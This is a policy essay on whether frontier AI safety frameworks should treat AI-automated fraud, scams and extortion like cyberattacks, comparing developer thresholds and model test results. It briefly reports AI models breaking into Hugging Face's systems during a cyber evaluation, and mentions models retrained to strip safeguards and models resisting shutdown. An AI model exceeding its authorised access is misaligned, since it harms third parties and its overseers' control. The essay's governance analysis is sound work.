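# Fraud and extortion run by AI agents as a catastrophic-risk threshold

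## How capability thresholds work, and why cyberattacks have one for full autonomy

A safety framework is a published policy in which an AI developer names the severe risks it tests its models for and commits to certain steps once a model could cause them. The research organisation METR proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic and OpenAI published the first frameworks late that year. Twelve companies, including Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, had one by December 2025, when METR compared them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Frameworks were voluntary at first, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish one and comply with it.

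The frameworks cover only a few risks. The three that METR found most often were biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research itself. Most other misuse falls under a developer's usage policy, the rules on what customers may do with a model. Developers enforce those rules by training models to refuse certain requests, monitoring traffic and banning accounts. OpenAI currently handles fraud this way. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a major model release, covers requests for help with fraud under the model's general behaviour, outside the risk categories of the company's framework. A usage policy governs customers after release, so it cannot stop a release as a framework can.

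The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, explained the short list in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). A risk is suitable if the model adds to the danger beyond what existing tools allow, the harm is severe and large in scale, there is a credible path to it, and it would come too fast or be too permanent to remedy later. The second condition requires a severity bar, the least harm that counts as catastrophic. The Forum put the economic part of that bar at tens of billions of dollars. This is close to the bar in the British government's National Risk Register, under which an event is catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or costs tens of billions of pounds. OpenAI's bar is higher, at hundreds of billions of dollars or thousands of deaths and grave injuries.

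### From threat model to safeguard

To assess a risk, analysts start with a threat model, which describes how a particular kind of attacker could use an AI model to cause severe harm. They break the attack into tasks and ask which ones the AI could take over. In biology, for example, OpenAI worries about someone with basic training who wants to make a known pathogen but lacks the expertise.

The developer uses the threat model to set a capability threshold, which is a level of model ability at which it must add safeguards or hold the model back. The Forum calls this an "if-then" structure and thinks it especially useful for harms that have not happened yet, because the developer decides how to respond before an incident occurs. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels. A model at High makes an existing route to severe harm considerably easier, and OpenAI must have safeguards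 in place before releasing it. A model at Critical opens a new kind of route to severe harm with no ready precedent, and safeguards must also cover its development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it.

The next step is to evaluate the model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written for legal compliance, explains that some tests can rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a high score does not prove that it has. OpenAI therefore also relies on expert testing and judgement. It treats a one-time measurement as a lower bound on what a model might do in the world, and has sometimes applied a threshold only because it could not rule out that a model had crossed it.

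The last step is to apply safeguards, which include training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring conversations with automated classifiers, limiting who gets access, and protecting the model's files against theft. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs, and OpenAI's leadership makes the decision.

### The cyber thresholds and the labour argument

For cybersecurity, OpenAI classes a model as High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". The model can do this either by automating operations from start to finish against reasonably hardened targets (roughly, organisations with sound ordinary defences) or by automating the discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities that matter in real operations. To reach the higher threshold, Critical, a model must either find and build working exploits for previously unknown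 flaws ("zero-days") of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human intervention, or devise and carry out new strategies of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

Both levels therefore depend on end-to-end autonomy, the ability to carry out every stage of an operation, from choosing targets to achieving the final goal, without a person doing any of them. OpenAI's stated reason is that removing the bottlenecks could upset the balance between attack and defence by automating existing attacks and multiplying their number. It does not say which bottleneck it means, but skilled labour is the obvious candidate. People who know how to break into a company are scarce and can work on only a few victims at a time, so they choose victims worth the trouble, and many badly defended organisations escape attack because nobody has got round to them.

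The last human stage matters so much because, while attacks still need human work, the gang's size limits how many it can run. If a gang has *H* hours of labour a week and each attack takes *h* of them, it can run *H/h* attacks a week. If AI does half the work, the gang can run twice as many. If AI does nine-tenths, it can run ten times as many, which is much worse for the victims but still limited by the gang's size. Once *h* falls to zero, the number of attacks depends instead on how much computing the gang can pay for, or on whatever bottleneck comes next.

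The same arithmetic supports an objection. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic on an online forum called the High threshold vague and pointed out that AI could hugely boost human hackers before it automated anything completely. A tenfold rise in attacks that still involved people might not trigger a threshold that requires full automation. The wording about vulnerabilities partly covers this case, since a model can meet it without running a whole attack. The critic was fairly relaxed about misuse in general, though, expecting small incidents to come to light before large ones, while a company could still withdraw a model running on its own computers.

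OpenAI's framework covers only risks that are "net new", but an old harm qualifies if existing tools could not have produced it at the same scale, at the same cost or in the hands of the same kind of attacker. This matters for fraud because a large increase in a familiar kind of attack can count, if the risk also meets the other criteria, including severity.

### Where the models stand

OpenAI's models passed through both cyber levels in 2026. Their scores had already risen sharply the year before. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), GPT-5 scored 27% on a hacking exercise in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in February 2026. Its later GPT-5.6 models stayed at High because, as OpenAI reported, they could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits in testing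 but could not carry out autonomous end-to-end attacks on hardened targets.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model then in development. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. Shortly before the announcement, in a separate incident, other OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both events as reasons for slowing down, including a two-week pause in one kind of training. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

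On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, the first model it had placed there. Two days later, having judged the new safeguards sufficient, the company released the model as GPT-6 Astra, with the most advanced cyber abilities initially open only to a small group of testers.

The evidence for the rating came largely from tests of finding and exploiting flaws. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, source code and standard tools, then supervised for safety without offering ideas. After 29 hours OpenAI had a working chain of exploits against a web browser build that lacked some of the public version's protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the chain to the official release. It also broke a hardened operating system within 12 hours. In tests by the outside firm Irregular, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software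 and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The evidence is therefore stronger for the claim about new exploits than for any claim that Astra could attack the best-defended organisations from start to finish.

A later test came closer to a whole operation. For the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a British government team ran three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network designed with no deliberate way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra broke in on 11 before an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November and rated both Critical, according to EconoTimes'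 *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. A security specialist working the same five hours would cost several times that. The result is limited as a forecast of crime because the testers had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. But the price is the relevant result for the labour argument, since at $50 a run, computing costs would hardly force an attacker to be choosy about victims.

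The thresholds may soon change. OpenAI said in August that it would revise the Preparedness Framework, but in November it was still rating models against the High and Critical levels.

### The parallel with fraud

Many kinds of fraud also require hours of someone's work. In romance-baiting, a scammer spends weeks talking to each victim to build a friendship or romance, then steers them into a fake investment. In data extortion, criminals steal an organisation's data and demand money not to publish it, so after the break-in someone must sort the files, set a price and bargain. In fraudulent remote work, someone must sit the interviews and do a remote job under a false identity, to collect the salary or gain access to the employer's systems.

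If a model could do all of this alone, the arithmetic of *H/h* would apply to scams as it does to hacking. OpenAI's framework lists "long-range autonomy" as an area for research, and its definition already includes deceiving people where an attack requires it. But that deception serves a cyberattack or another harm on the short list. A model that could only trick people into handing over their savings would not meet the cyber threshold, regardless of the number of victims.

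The comparison is imperfect. Hacking takes rare skills, whereas much of the work in a romance scam takes patience and fluency in the victim's language. Criminals can hire people with those qualities more cheaply, so automation may save them less per victim. Labour may also not be what most limits an operation's size. Stolen money has to pass through bank accounts or cryptocurrency exchanges, and a gang that can move only so much of it gains little from talking to more victims. Data extortion differs because its first half is a cyberattack, which the existing thresholds already cover.

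There are three positions on whether safety frameworks should treat fraud like cyberattacks. The first is to list fraud alongside cyberattacks, as Meta already does, and set a threshold for models that can run a scheme from start to finish. The second is to leave fraud to usage policies, on the grounds that individual losses are too small and the crime too familiar for rules meant for catastrophes. The third, which draws on recent law, is to count fraud only when a single AI-run incident does enough damage to meet a minimum level of severity on its own.

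## The case for inclusion: Meta's framework already lists fraud, extortion and scams

Meta has counted large-scale fraud among its catastrophic risks since its first safety framework. The Frontier AI Framework (Meta, 2025), published on 3 February 2025, listed six outcomes Meta wanted to prevent, three involving chemical or biological weapons and three under cybersecurity. The first two cyber outcomes, which resembled OpenAI's, were an automated break-in at a well-protected company and the automated discovery and exploitation of unknown flaws in popular software. The third, Cyber 3, was "widespread economic damage to individuals or corporations via scaled long form fraud and scams".

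For each outcome, Meta gave at least one threat scenario describing how it could come about, along with examples of the abilities a model would need. The scenario for Cyber 3, TS.3.1, described a model running a scam such as romance-baiting from end to end. The model would groom the victim, evade detection, coordinate across several platforms and move the money, all for much less than the same services cost on the black market. Cyber 3 therefore tested end-to-end autonomy, much like the cyber thresholds.

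The second version is Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dated 7 April 2026. Meta announced it the next day in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The two versions of Cyber 3 compare as follows.

| | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | "Widespread economic damage" | "Large-scale casualties or significant financial loss" |
| Victims | Individuals or corporations | Individuals or organisations |
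| Crimes | Long-form fraud and scams | Long-form fraud, extortion and scams |
| Examples | Romance-baiting | Romance-baiting, phishing (deceptive messages), baiting (false offers), impersonation |
| What the model automates | The whole scam, including grooming, evasion, work across platforms and moving money | One or more stages, with choosing victims, messaging and inventing personas added to the list |
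| Cost comparison | Much cheaper than black-market services | Much cheaper or quicker than would be feasible without frontier AI |
| Example abilities | Using websites and software tools; planning and carrying out long tasks | Automated financial operations; automated account management |
| Main test of the model's role | "Uniquely enable" | "Substantially contribute" |

The most important change is that a model no longer has to run the whole scam. Meta now joins the stages with "and/or", so a model that handled only the conversations could qualify if it greatly increased the number of scams. This avoids the objection that OpenAI's High threshold doesn't cover partial automation. But the new test is less precise. A tester can observe whether a model completes a scam alone, but Meta doesn't say how to measure how many more scams criminals could run, or how large an increase counts as "significantly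 scaled".

Meta also changed its view of what a scammer most needs from a model. The 2025 framework mentioned only a general ability to use tools and carry out long plans. The new one gives two specific examples. In automated financial operations, a model moves money through chains of bank accounts, payment services and cryptocurrency wallets, and adapts to anti-money-laundering checks. In automated account management, it creates and runs tens of thousands of realistic social media and financial accounts despite verification systems. Both require little human help, and neither involves persuading a victim. The examples suggest that Meta sees bank accounts and laundering as bottlenecks alongside labour. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* says that an outside firm it hired to study scams likewise found that AI could help scammers most outside the conversation with the victim.

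The addition of extortion is harder to interpret. The examples in TS.3.1 all involve deception, and neither of the two abilities has much to do with making threats. Data extortion after a break-in already fits Cyber 1, whose scenario includes holding a company to ransom. "Casualties" is also an odd word to use for fraud, but Meta uses the same phrase for all three cyber outcomes in version 2, so it may have just standardised the wording. Its change log and announcement do not mention rewriting Cyber 3.

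### From "uniquely enable" to "substantially contribute"

In 2025, Meta would rate a model Critical if a threat scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Fraud could hardly ever meet that test, because criminals were already running romance-baiting scams with human workers, and a gang that lost access to one model could try another. The framework also had a lower level, High, for models that gave significant help towards a scenario, so a model useful to scammers could still have faced restrictions.

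Under version 2, a model reaches High if releasing it could "substantially contribute" to a scenario, which Meta defines as being a material factor in the outcome. It reaches Critical if developing it further could do so. A model also reaches Critical if it would uniquely enable a scenario, the older phrase, and Meta cannot reduce its risk in the planned release. The new standard is much easier to meet for fraud, because a model can be a material factor in a scam that criminals could have run without it.

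Meta made the consequences milder at the same time. It changed the heading for High from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", and the heading for Critical from "Stop development" to "Develop with mitigations". The practical difference is smaller than these labels suggest, because even in 2025 Meta planned to reduce a High model's risk to moderate, the level at which it could release the model. Together, the two changes would probably mean that more models need safeguards against fraud and fewer stay unreleased because of it.

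### Does fraud meet Meta's own criteria?

Meta aims to limit its framework to risks that are plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. A risk that fails any of these four criteria should therefore be left to the company's other safety work.

Cyber 3 easily meets the first criterion, plausibility. A risk is plausible if Meta can identify a causal path to the outcome and define a scenario that testers can simulate. Criminals follow this path every day, and researchers have described its stages in detail. Few other risks in safety frameworks have such a well-documented threat model.

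The second criterion requires harm that is large in scale, devastating and potentially irreversible. Cyber 3 can meet it only if Meta adds up the losses of many victims, since no single victim of romance-baiting loses enough. Meta implicitly accepts adding up losses this way by listing the outcome. But it has not said how large the total must be to count as "significant financial loss", whereas OpenAI's severity bar includes a figure.

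Fraud fits the net new criterion less well. Meta defines the criterion much as OpenAI does, by scale, cost and kind of attacker, but compares the outcome with what people could achieve without general-purpose AI. Organised gangs already defraud people around the world on an industrial scale, so the outcome itself is not new. Meta seems to address this in TS.3.1, which covers only scams that AI has made significantly cheaper or quicker and has significantly scaled up, so the new element would be the cost or the volume.

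The type of criminal could also be new. *How Agentic AI Will Industrialize Financial Scams*, by the consultancy BCG, predicts that capable agents would let individuals and small teams run sophisticated scams, and might draw thousands of new people into scamming. This fits the criterion better than lower costs for existing gangs would. If one person could run a romance-baiting operation that now takes hundreds of staff, it would be a different kind of threat.

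This risks being circular, because almost any existing crime becomes net new once its description includes a lower price. Much depends on how much cheaper "significantly" means, and on what the new model is compared with. Meta added the words about general-purpose AI in version 2 so that criminals' use of earlier models would not make the next one look harmless. Yet its definition of an uplift study, an experiment that measures how much a model helps people with a task, still allows the control group to use existing AI models. A new model that only matched its competitors would show little uplift in such a study, even if it made scams far cheaper than they were before AI. Meta does not explain which comparison determines whether an outcome is net new.

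The last criterion is the hardest for fraud to meet. The harm must be felt immediately once the outcome occurs, or be inevitable because no feasible remedy exists. Romance-baiting takes weeks or months per victim, and national losses build up over years. During that time, banks can block payments, platforms can close accounts and a developer can cut off a customer. Meta's wording on time and scale partly addresses this. A model running tens of thousands of accounts at once could reach many people before anyone recognised the pattern, and money that has passed through a long chain of wallets may be gone for good. But running a scheme quickly does not put its effects beyond remedy, and a model may still need weeks to win someone's trust.

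Meta acknowledges that some catastrophic harms unfold gradually or can be partly remedied, but it leaves those to safety processes outside the framework. Most fraud fits that description. Either Meta believes that automation would make fraud fast or permanent enough to qualify, or it has applied the fourth criterion loosely. If it applied the criterion loosely, Cyber 3 is not necessarily a mistake, since the criterion itself may be too narrow, but the case for a fraud threshold cannot then rest on Meta's criteria alone.

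### The argument from labour

Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 insiders from romance-baiting operations in Southeast Asia between 2022 and 2025. Of these, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them survivors of human trafficking, and 30 held higher positions such as team leader or money launderer. In one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% found victims and built their trust. The other 13% handled the investment fraud, laundering, technology and management.

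The conversational work is unusually easy to automate because it takes place in text and the operators follow playbooks. One survivor told the researchers that workers copied and pasted scripted dialogue, although they also had training in manipulation.

As a rough estimate, if AI did all the work of the 87% and the division filled all 300 places with the kinds of staff it still needed, it could handle nearly eight times as many victims (1 ÷ 0.13 ≈ 7.7). This assumes that the remaining work grows in proportion to the number of victims and that the gang could find enough people to do it, which is doubtful for skilled launderers. Automating the remaining work too would remove this limit, and Meta's example of automated financial operations covers part of that work.

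Making scam conversations cheaper would also change who becomes a victim. Gressel and colleagues found that operators screen people early for wealth and vulnerabilities such as loneliness, because building trust takes so much time. Someone with modest savings may escape because weeks of messages would not be worth the gang's time. Automation would weaken this protection, as it would for badly defended organisations.

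Automation could save syndicates more than wages. This labour is cheap and often forced, but a syndicate must also house, guard and train its workers and secure protection from local officials. The researchers identified more than 500 suspected sites in Cambodia, Myanmar, Laos and the Philippines. Replacing compounds with software would leave police much less to find and raid. But a profitable business has little reason to reorganise, and the researchers acknowledge that syndicates might prefer to keep their present methods. Automation could also reduce the demand for trafficked workers, a benefit that a threshold based on victims' losses would not count.

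### Present harm, lost money and testing before release

Criminals already use AI to commit fraud. Gressel and colleagues found language models in wide use inside scam organisations. A developer can therefore check its threat model for fraud against real operations and revise it as they change, whereas for biological weapons it has to reason about attacks that have not happened. Supporters of a fraud threshold can also argue that it would be strange to prepare for hypothetical disasters while leaving out a crime that is ruining people now.

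One objection is that present harm shows what criminals can already do without the next model, while a threshold should depend on the harm that would not happen without that model. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) recommends measuring a model against existing threats, but argues that an unsolved problem in some field does not excuse developers who would add to it. This is a good reason not to dismiss fraud for being common, though it does not show how much a new model would add.

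The claim that victims seldom recover their money has only indirect support. Gressel and colleagues cite estimates that criminals laundered more than $75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency through scam-linked accounts in four years, and that police catch fewer than 0.05% of the perpetrators. Both figures suggest a low recovery rate, though neither measures it directly. *Elevating Fraud and Scams as a National Security Threat* (Bera, 2025) describes an exception, in which the US Department of Justice sought the forfeiture of about 127,000 bitcoin, worth roughly $15 billion, from the founder of a Cambodian scam network, who held the keys. A forfeiture claim does not ensure that victims are repaid, and it cannot undo the emotional harm of a fake romance.

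The best argument for a threshold rather than more policing is that a threshold makes a developer test a model before release. With only a usage policy, a company may not learn what its model can do for scammers until it starts banning them. Meta's listing led the company to commission a study of how scams work and to test Muse Spark's ability at social engineering (manipulating people into doing something) before rating the model's overall cyber risk as moderate.

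Early testing matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) at the AI Security Institute asked 14 models for help with romance scams, impersonation of chief executives and identity theft. Overall, 5.6% of the answers contained material ready for a criminal to use, compared with 22.5% among models that someone had retrained to remove their safeguards. The researchers concluded that text models offered little practical help at the time. However, many of the low scores reflected refusals, which don't show what a model could do without its safeguards. A developer can tighten the safeguards on a model it hosts but cannot take back published weights, so it needs to know before release what an open-weight model could do for a scammer.

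### Who else has proposed a fraud threshold

Few people have proposed a catastrophic-risk threshold for fraud. The clearest proposal outside Meta is a February 2025 paper by Raman and colleagues at the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity of the University of California, Berkeley, which recommends thresholds for eight kinds of intolerable risk. Under persuasion and manipulation, the paper includes AI-assisted methods that are better than existing ones at extracting sensitive information or cloning identities for "successful fraud campaigns".

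Unlike Cyber 3, this threshold concerns better techniques for deceiving people and stealing identities, so a model could cross it without automating a scheme or moving any money. The paper also attaches no sum to it, and the evidence in the same entry is mostly about political persuasion. The researchers say that crossing one of their thresholds might call for stronger risk management and need not halt a model's development. Their broader contribution is a definition of intolerable risk that includes economic loss and harms that build up over time. The first draft, from November 2024, covered only malicious uses of particular capabilities. They widened it after talking with outside experts and reading draft European rules, because they had concluded that cumulative effects were the most likely source of insidious harm.

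Other companies' frameworks offer some precedent for this wider view. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a minority address unlawful discrimination at scale or child sexual exploitation. Like fraud, both consist of many separate injuries to individuals. A developer whose framework covers either cannot easily exclude fraud merely because it involves no single catastrophic event.

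Meta has its own reasons to take fraud seriously, though it has not said that they explain Cyber 3. Scammers look for victims on its platforms. Horwitz and Tham (2025), reporting for Reuters on internal documents, found that Meta's own research suggested its products were a pillar of the global fraud economy. Meta therefore has more data on scams than most AI developers and more responsibility for them.

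Others who want stronger action against AI-assisted fraud have proposed different measures. *ScamAgents* (2025), which describes an AI agent built to hold scam conversations, calls for better safeguards, regulatory oversight and adversarial testing. The National Consumers League (2025), an American advocacy group, wants heavier penalties, a right to reach a human representative and the use of existing consumer law. Bera, writing for the Aspen Institute, proposes treating scams as a national security threat, which would bring in intelligence agencies and sanctions.

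Governments have so far taken a similar approach. In March 2026, The Record reported on an American executive order that emphasised policing, diplomacy and restitution for victims, and on a British strategy to shift more responsibility onto telecoms, technology and financial firms. The same month, Meta signed a voluntary industry accord against online scams at a United Nations summit in Vienna, according to its *Fighting Scammers and Protecting People With New Technology and Partnerships* (2026). Google, Microsoft and Amazon also signed, as did OpenAI, which leaves fraud to its usage policy.

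## The case for leaving fraud to usage policies

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind set no threshold for fraud and say little about why. Their reasons can mostly be inferred from how they define catastrophic harm and from OpenAI's published criteria for choosing which risks to track.

### Where other frameworks put fraud

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 does not mention fraud, scams or financial crime. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for harms on the scale of existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and leaves other concerns to its usage policy and its research on social impacts. The scaling policy has no threshold for cyberattacks either, so treating fraud like hacking would not change it. Anthropic's separate framework for complying with California's law does include cyberattacks, along with weapons, sabotage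 by AI and loss of control. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal for new legislation also omitted fraud. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, the proposal's four catastrophic risks were biological weapons, large-scale discovery of software flaws, loss of control, and AI that automates its own research.

The harmful manipulation category in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) comes closer. In 2025 the company defined it as misuse of a model to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts", according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). A romance scammer changes a victim's beliefs and behaviour, but the category is for misuse that could cause large-scale harm. It also concerns only a model's power to manipulate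 people, which is one of several abilities a scam requires. Whether a wave of scams would count depends on which contexts Google identifies as high stakes.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no fraud category. Its companion framework for legal compliance names extortion and theft, but lists them under loss of control, as things a model might do autonomously. That category is a poor fit for extortion by a criminal who directs the model and stays in charge of it.

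| Framework | Risks covered | Fraud, scams or financial crime |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | No mention |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research and misalignment | No category of its own; manipulation is the nearest |
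| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | No category of its own |
| OpenAI, compliance framework, May 2026 | Weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; loss of control | Extortion and theft, as autonomous conduct by a model |

Microsoft, Amazon and xAI also have frameworks. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, whose members included Microsoft and Amazon but not xAI, found that every member's framework covered at least two of three areas: weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyberattacks and dangerous autonomous behaviour. The survey lists only the areas where companies agree, so it doesn't show whether any one company leaves fraud out. For example, Meta, another member, had already included fraud in its framework, but fraud isn't on the list.

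Leaving fraud out of a framework also doesn't prove that the company considered the risk and rejected it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for risks beyond those already on their lists. Fraud is a known risk, but some developers may have inherited a list that didn't include it.

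### OpenAI's criteria applied to fraud

OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. Tracking means setting thresholds for the risk and testing models against them. A risk counts as severe if it could cause thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's framework partly inspired these criteria, so the two companies have reached opposite conclusions about fraud from nearly the same list.

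OpenAI's wording makes plausibility slightly harder to establish than it might seem, because it requires a causal path to severe harm as OpenAI defines it. A scam can clearly ruin a family, but showing how scams could lead to hundreds of billions of dollars in losses requires an argument about scale.

The severity criterion raises the same problem more directly. If each victim lost $20,000, a figure used only for illustration, it would take ten million victims to reach $200 billion. OpenAI's definition does not require the damage to come from a single event or occur within a set time, so losses could be added up. OpenAI already adds up harm in one of the risks it is researching but does not yet track, a model that can survive, copy itself, acquire resources and commit illegal acts that "collectively" cause severe harm. OpenAI would start tracking this risk if a model developed that ability.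 The category does not cover a scam operation under a criminal's control, which would not need to copy itself or resist shutdown.

OpenAI's measurability criterion, which has no equivalent at Meta, requires that the company be able to build or adopt tests of abilities that "closely track" the potential for severe harm. A tester can watch a model try to run a simulated scam, but the result may be a poor guide to real losses if those depend on access to bank accounts. When OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) quoted an unnamed safety researcher who found the change reasonable, partly because persuasion is hard to evaluate before release. OpenAI still takes this view of manipulation and prefers to monitor for it after release, but Google DeepMind told Axios that it had developed a new suite of evaluations for manipulation.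 The companies evidently disagree about how much testing can achieve. Fraud at least has a clearer end point than a change of opinion, since the victim either pays or doesn't.

### Whether a cheaper crime is a new one

The most intuitive reason to keep fraud out of a safety framework is that it is far older than AI, and police, courts and banks have long dealt with it. OpenAI observes that past deployments are an important source of information about existing risks, whereas a new kind of severe harm may call for safeguards before it first occurs. On this view, a company can learn about fraud from experience and adjust its usage policy.

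But an old harm can still be "net new" for OpenAI if AI changes its scale, its cost or the kind of criminal who commits it. OpenAI gives the tools available in 2021 as an example baseline, which is clearer than Meta's version. That baseline predates current chatbots, so the next model's contribution to fraud can count as net new even if scammers already use those chatbots.

Cost is the difficult part of the criterion, since any saving could make an old scam count as new. The criterion makes more sense alongside the severity bar, so that a lower cost counts only if it leads to severe harm that the older tools could not have caused at that price.

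Cheaper labour could add victims in groups that are unprofitable for human scammers to approach. If one in a hundred people in a group would lose $5,000 to a scam, the expected takings are $50 per person approached. A gang will leave the group alone if human scammers cost $200 per person approached, but it can profitably approach everyone if an AI agent costs $2. If the gang was already approaching everyone in a richer group, with expected takings of $1,000 per person, cheaper labour increases its profit without adding victims.

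The effect of cheaper fraud depends on how many people are worth approaching at the new cost but were not at the old one, and the fall in cost alone is not enough to determine that number. If there are millions, cheap fraud would be a different phenomenon from the fraud of 2021. If gangs already reach most of the people who would pay, or can't launder any more money than they do now, automation mainly makes criminals richer.

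OpenAI set a threshold for cyberattacks even though hacking is also an old crime, so it can't reject one for fraud merely because fraud is familiar.

Some cyberattacks hit hospitals or power grids, so a large rise in the number of attacks also raises the chance of one very destructive event. A large rise in romance scams, by contrast, mostly produces more losses of the usual size. Opponents of a fraud threshold would therefore have a stronger case if they questioned the severity of AI-run fraud rather than its novelty.

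Even if fraud qualified as a catastrophic-risk category, individual models might escape restrictions. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes fixed baselines, which compare a model with the world at a certain date, from marginal baselines, which measure how much the model adds to the risk from other models. Fixed baselines can penalise a careful developer while its rivals carry on, but marginal baselines allow "risk creep", where each release adds little and the total keeps growing. OpenAI uses a fixed baseline to choose its categories but may relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model with weaker ones. Google DeepMind likewise treats the added risk of a release as low when similar models with few safeguards are already public. Marginal comparisons could matter more than fixed ones for fraud, because many models may reach a useful level of ability at about the same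 time.

### Time to respond, and who should do it

The most persuasive argument for relying on usage policies is that most fraud unfolds slowly, so banks, platforms and developers usually have time to respond. The release of a pathogen allows no comparable time. OpenAI's last criterion, that harm be instantaneous or irremediable, makes this difference a formal test.

The argument depends on someone noticing the fraud early enough. Suppose a gang's agents start a million romance-baiting conversations in the same week, and each takes two months to reach the first large payment. Victims would have few losses to report for most of that time, and then a great many at once. Someone could still catch the operation earlier by monitoring messages or account creation, but official loss figures would be little help. The argument for waiting is also considerably weaker for an open-weight model, because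 the developer can't withdraw it.

OpenAI does not seem to apply this criterion very strictly to hacking. More automated attacks on ordinary companies would also cause damage over months, one victim at a time, and insurers and security firms would notice. The severe cases justify having a hacking category, which then covers ordinary attacks too.

A related argument is that other institutions are better placed to act. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) moved persuasion out of the tracked risks and left it to the company's rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. It also argued that many problems with persuasion needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level". One could say the same of fraud. The money usually has to pass through a bank or an exchange, which can stop it, and only the police can arrest anyone. A developer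 may see just a few affectionate messages and be unable to tell whether the customer is a scammer, a novelist or a shy person.

Yet the same division of labour exists in cybersecurity, where software companies fix the flaws and security teams defend the networks. OpenAI sets a threshold there anyway, and when a model reaches High, the company is committed to helping improve cyberdefence as well as to its own safeguards. A fraud threshold could similarly require a developer to warn banks and platforms about a model's abilities before release. This would be useful because they can't test a model they don't have access to.

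Developers can study fraud without a threshold. According to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic's New AI Harm Framework Invites Risk Nuance to Today's Models*, Anthropic used a separate framework for assessing harms to examine what could go wrong when its models operate a computer. It found that unauthorised automation on banking platforms might lead to fraud, and identified places where it might need more monitoring and enforcement. Supporters of a threshold want roughly the same assessment, but they want a model's release to depend on the result.

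### Attention in the top tier

OpenAI says it sets a high severity bar so that the worst risks receive attention in proportion to their size. Tracking a risk takes a lot of work, and the Safety Advisory Group must review reports on both the tests and the safeguards. If OpenAI added fraud, the same group would have to consider scams as well as pathogens.

Other developers also want to keep their lists of catastrophic risks short. Anthropic prefers to keep its policy focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most rather than expand it to cover every obligation the company faces. It meant mainly legal obligations, but the reasoning extends easily to fraud. Google DeepMind (2025) sharpened the definitions of its critical levels to identify the threats that need the most rigorous governance.

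In August 2026, OpenAI was dealing with both Astra and the break-in at Hugging Face, and would have had little attention to spare for scams. If every capable model crossed the fraud threshold, the false alarms might also lead staff to treat crossing any threshold as routine, even one for biological weapons.

It is unclear how much adding fraud to a list of catastrophic risks would divert attention from weapons. Scams and pathogens mostly require different experts, and a developer that enforces a usage policy presumably already employs some who understand scams. Both risks would still take up the time of the same senior reviewers and executives. Meta has had fraud on its list since early 2025 but has published nothing that shows whether this diverted attention.

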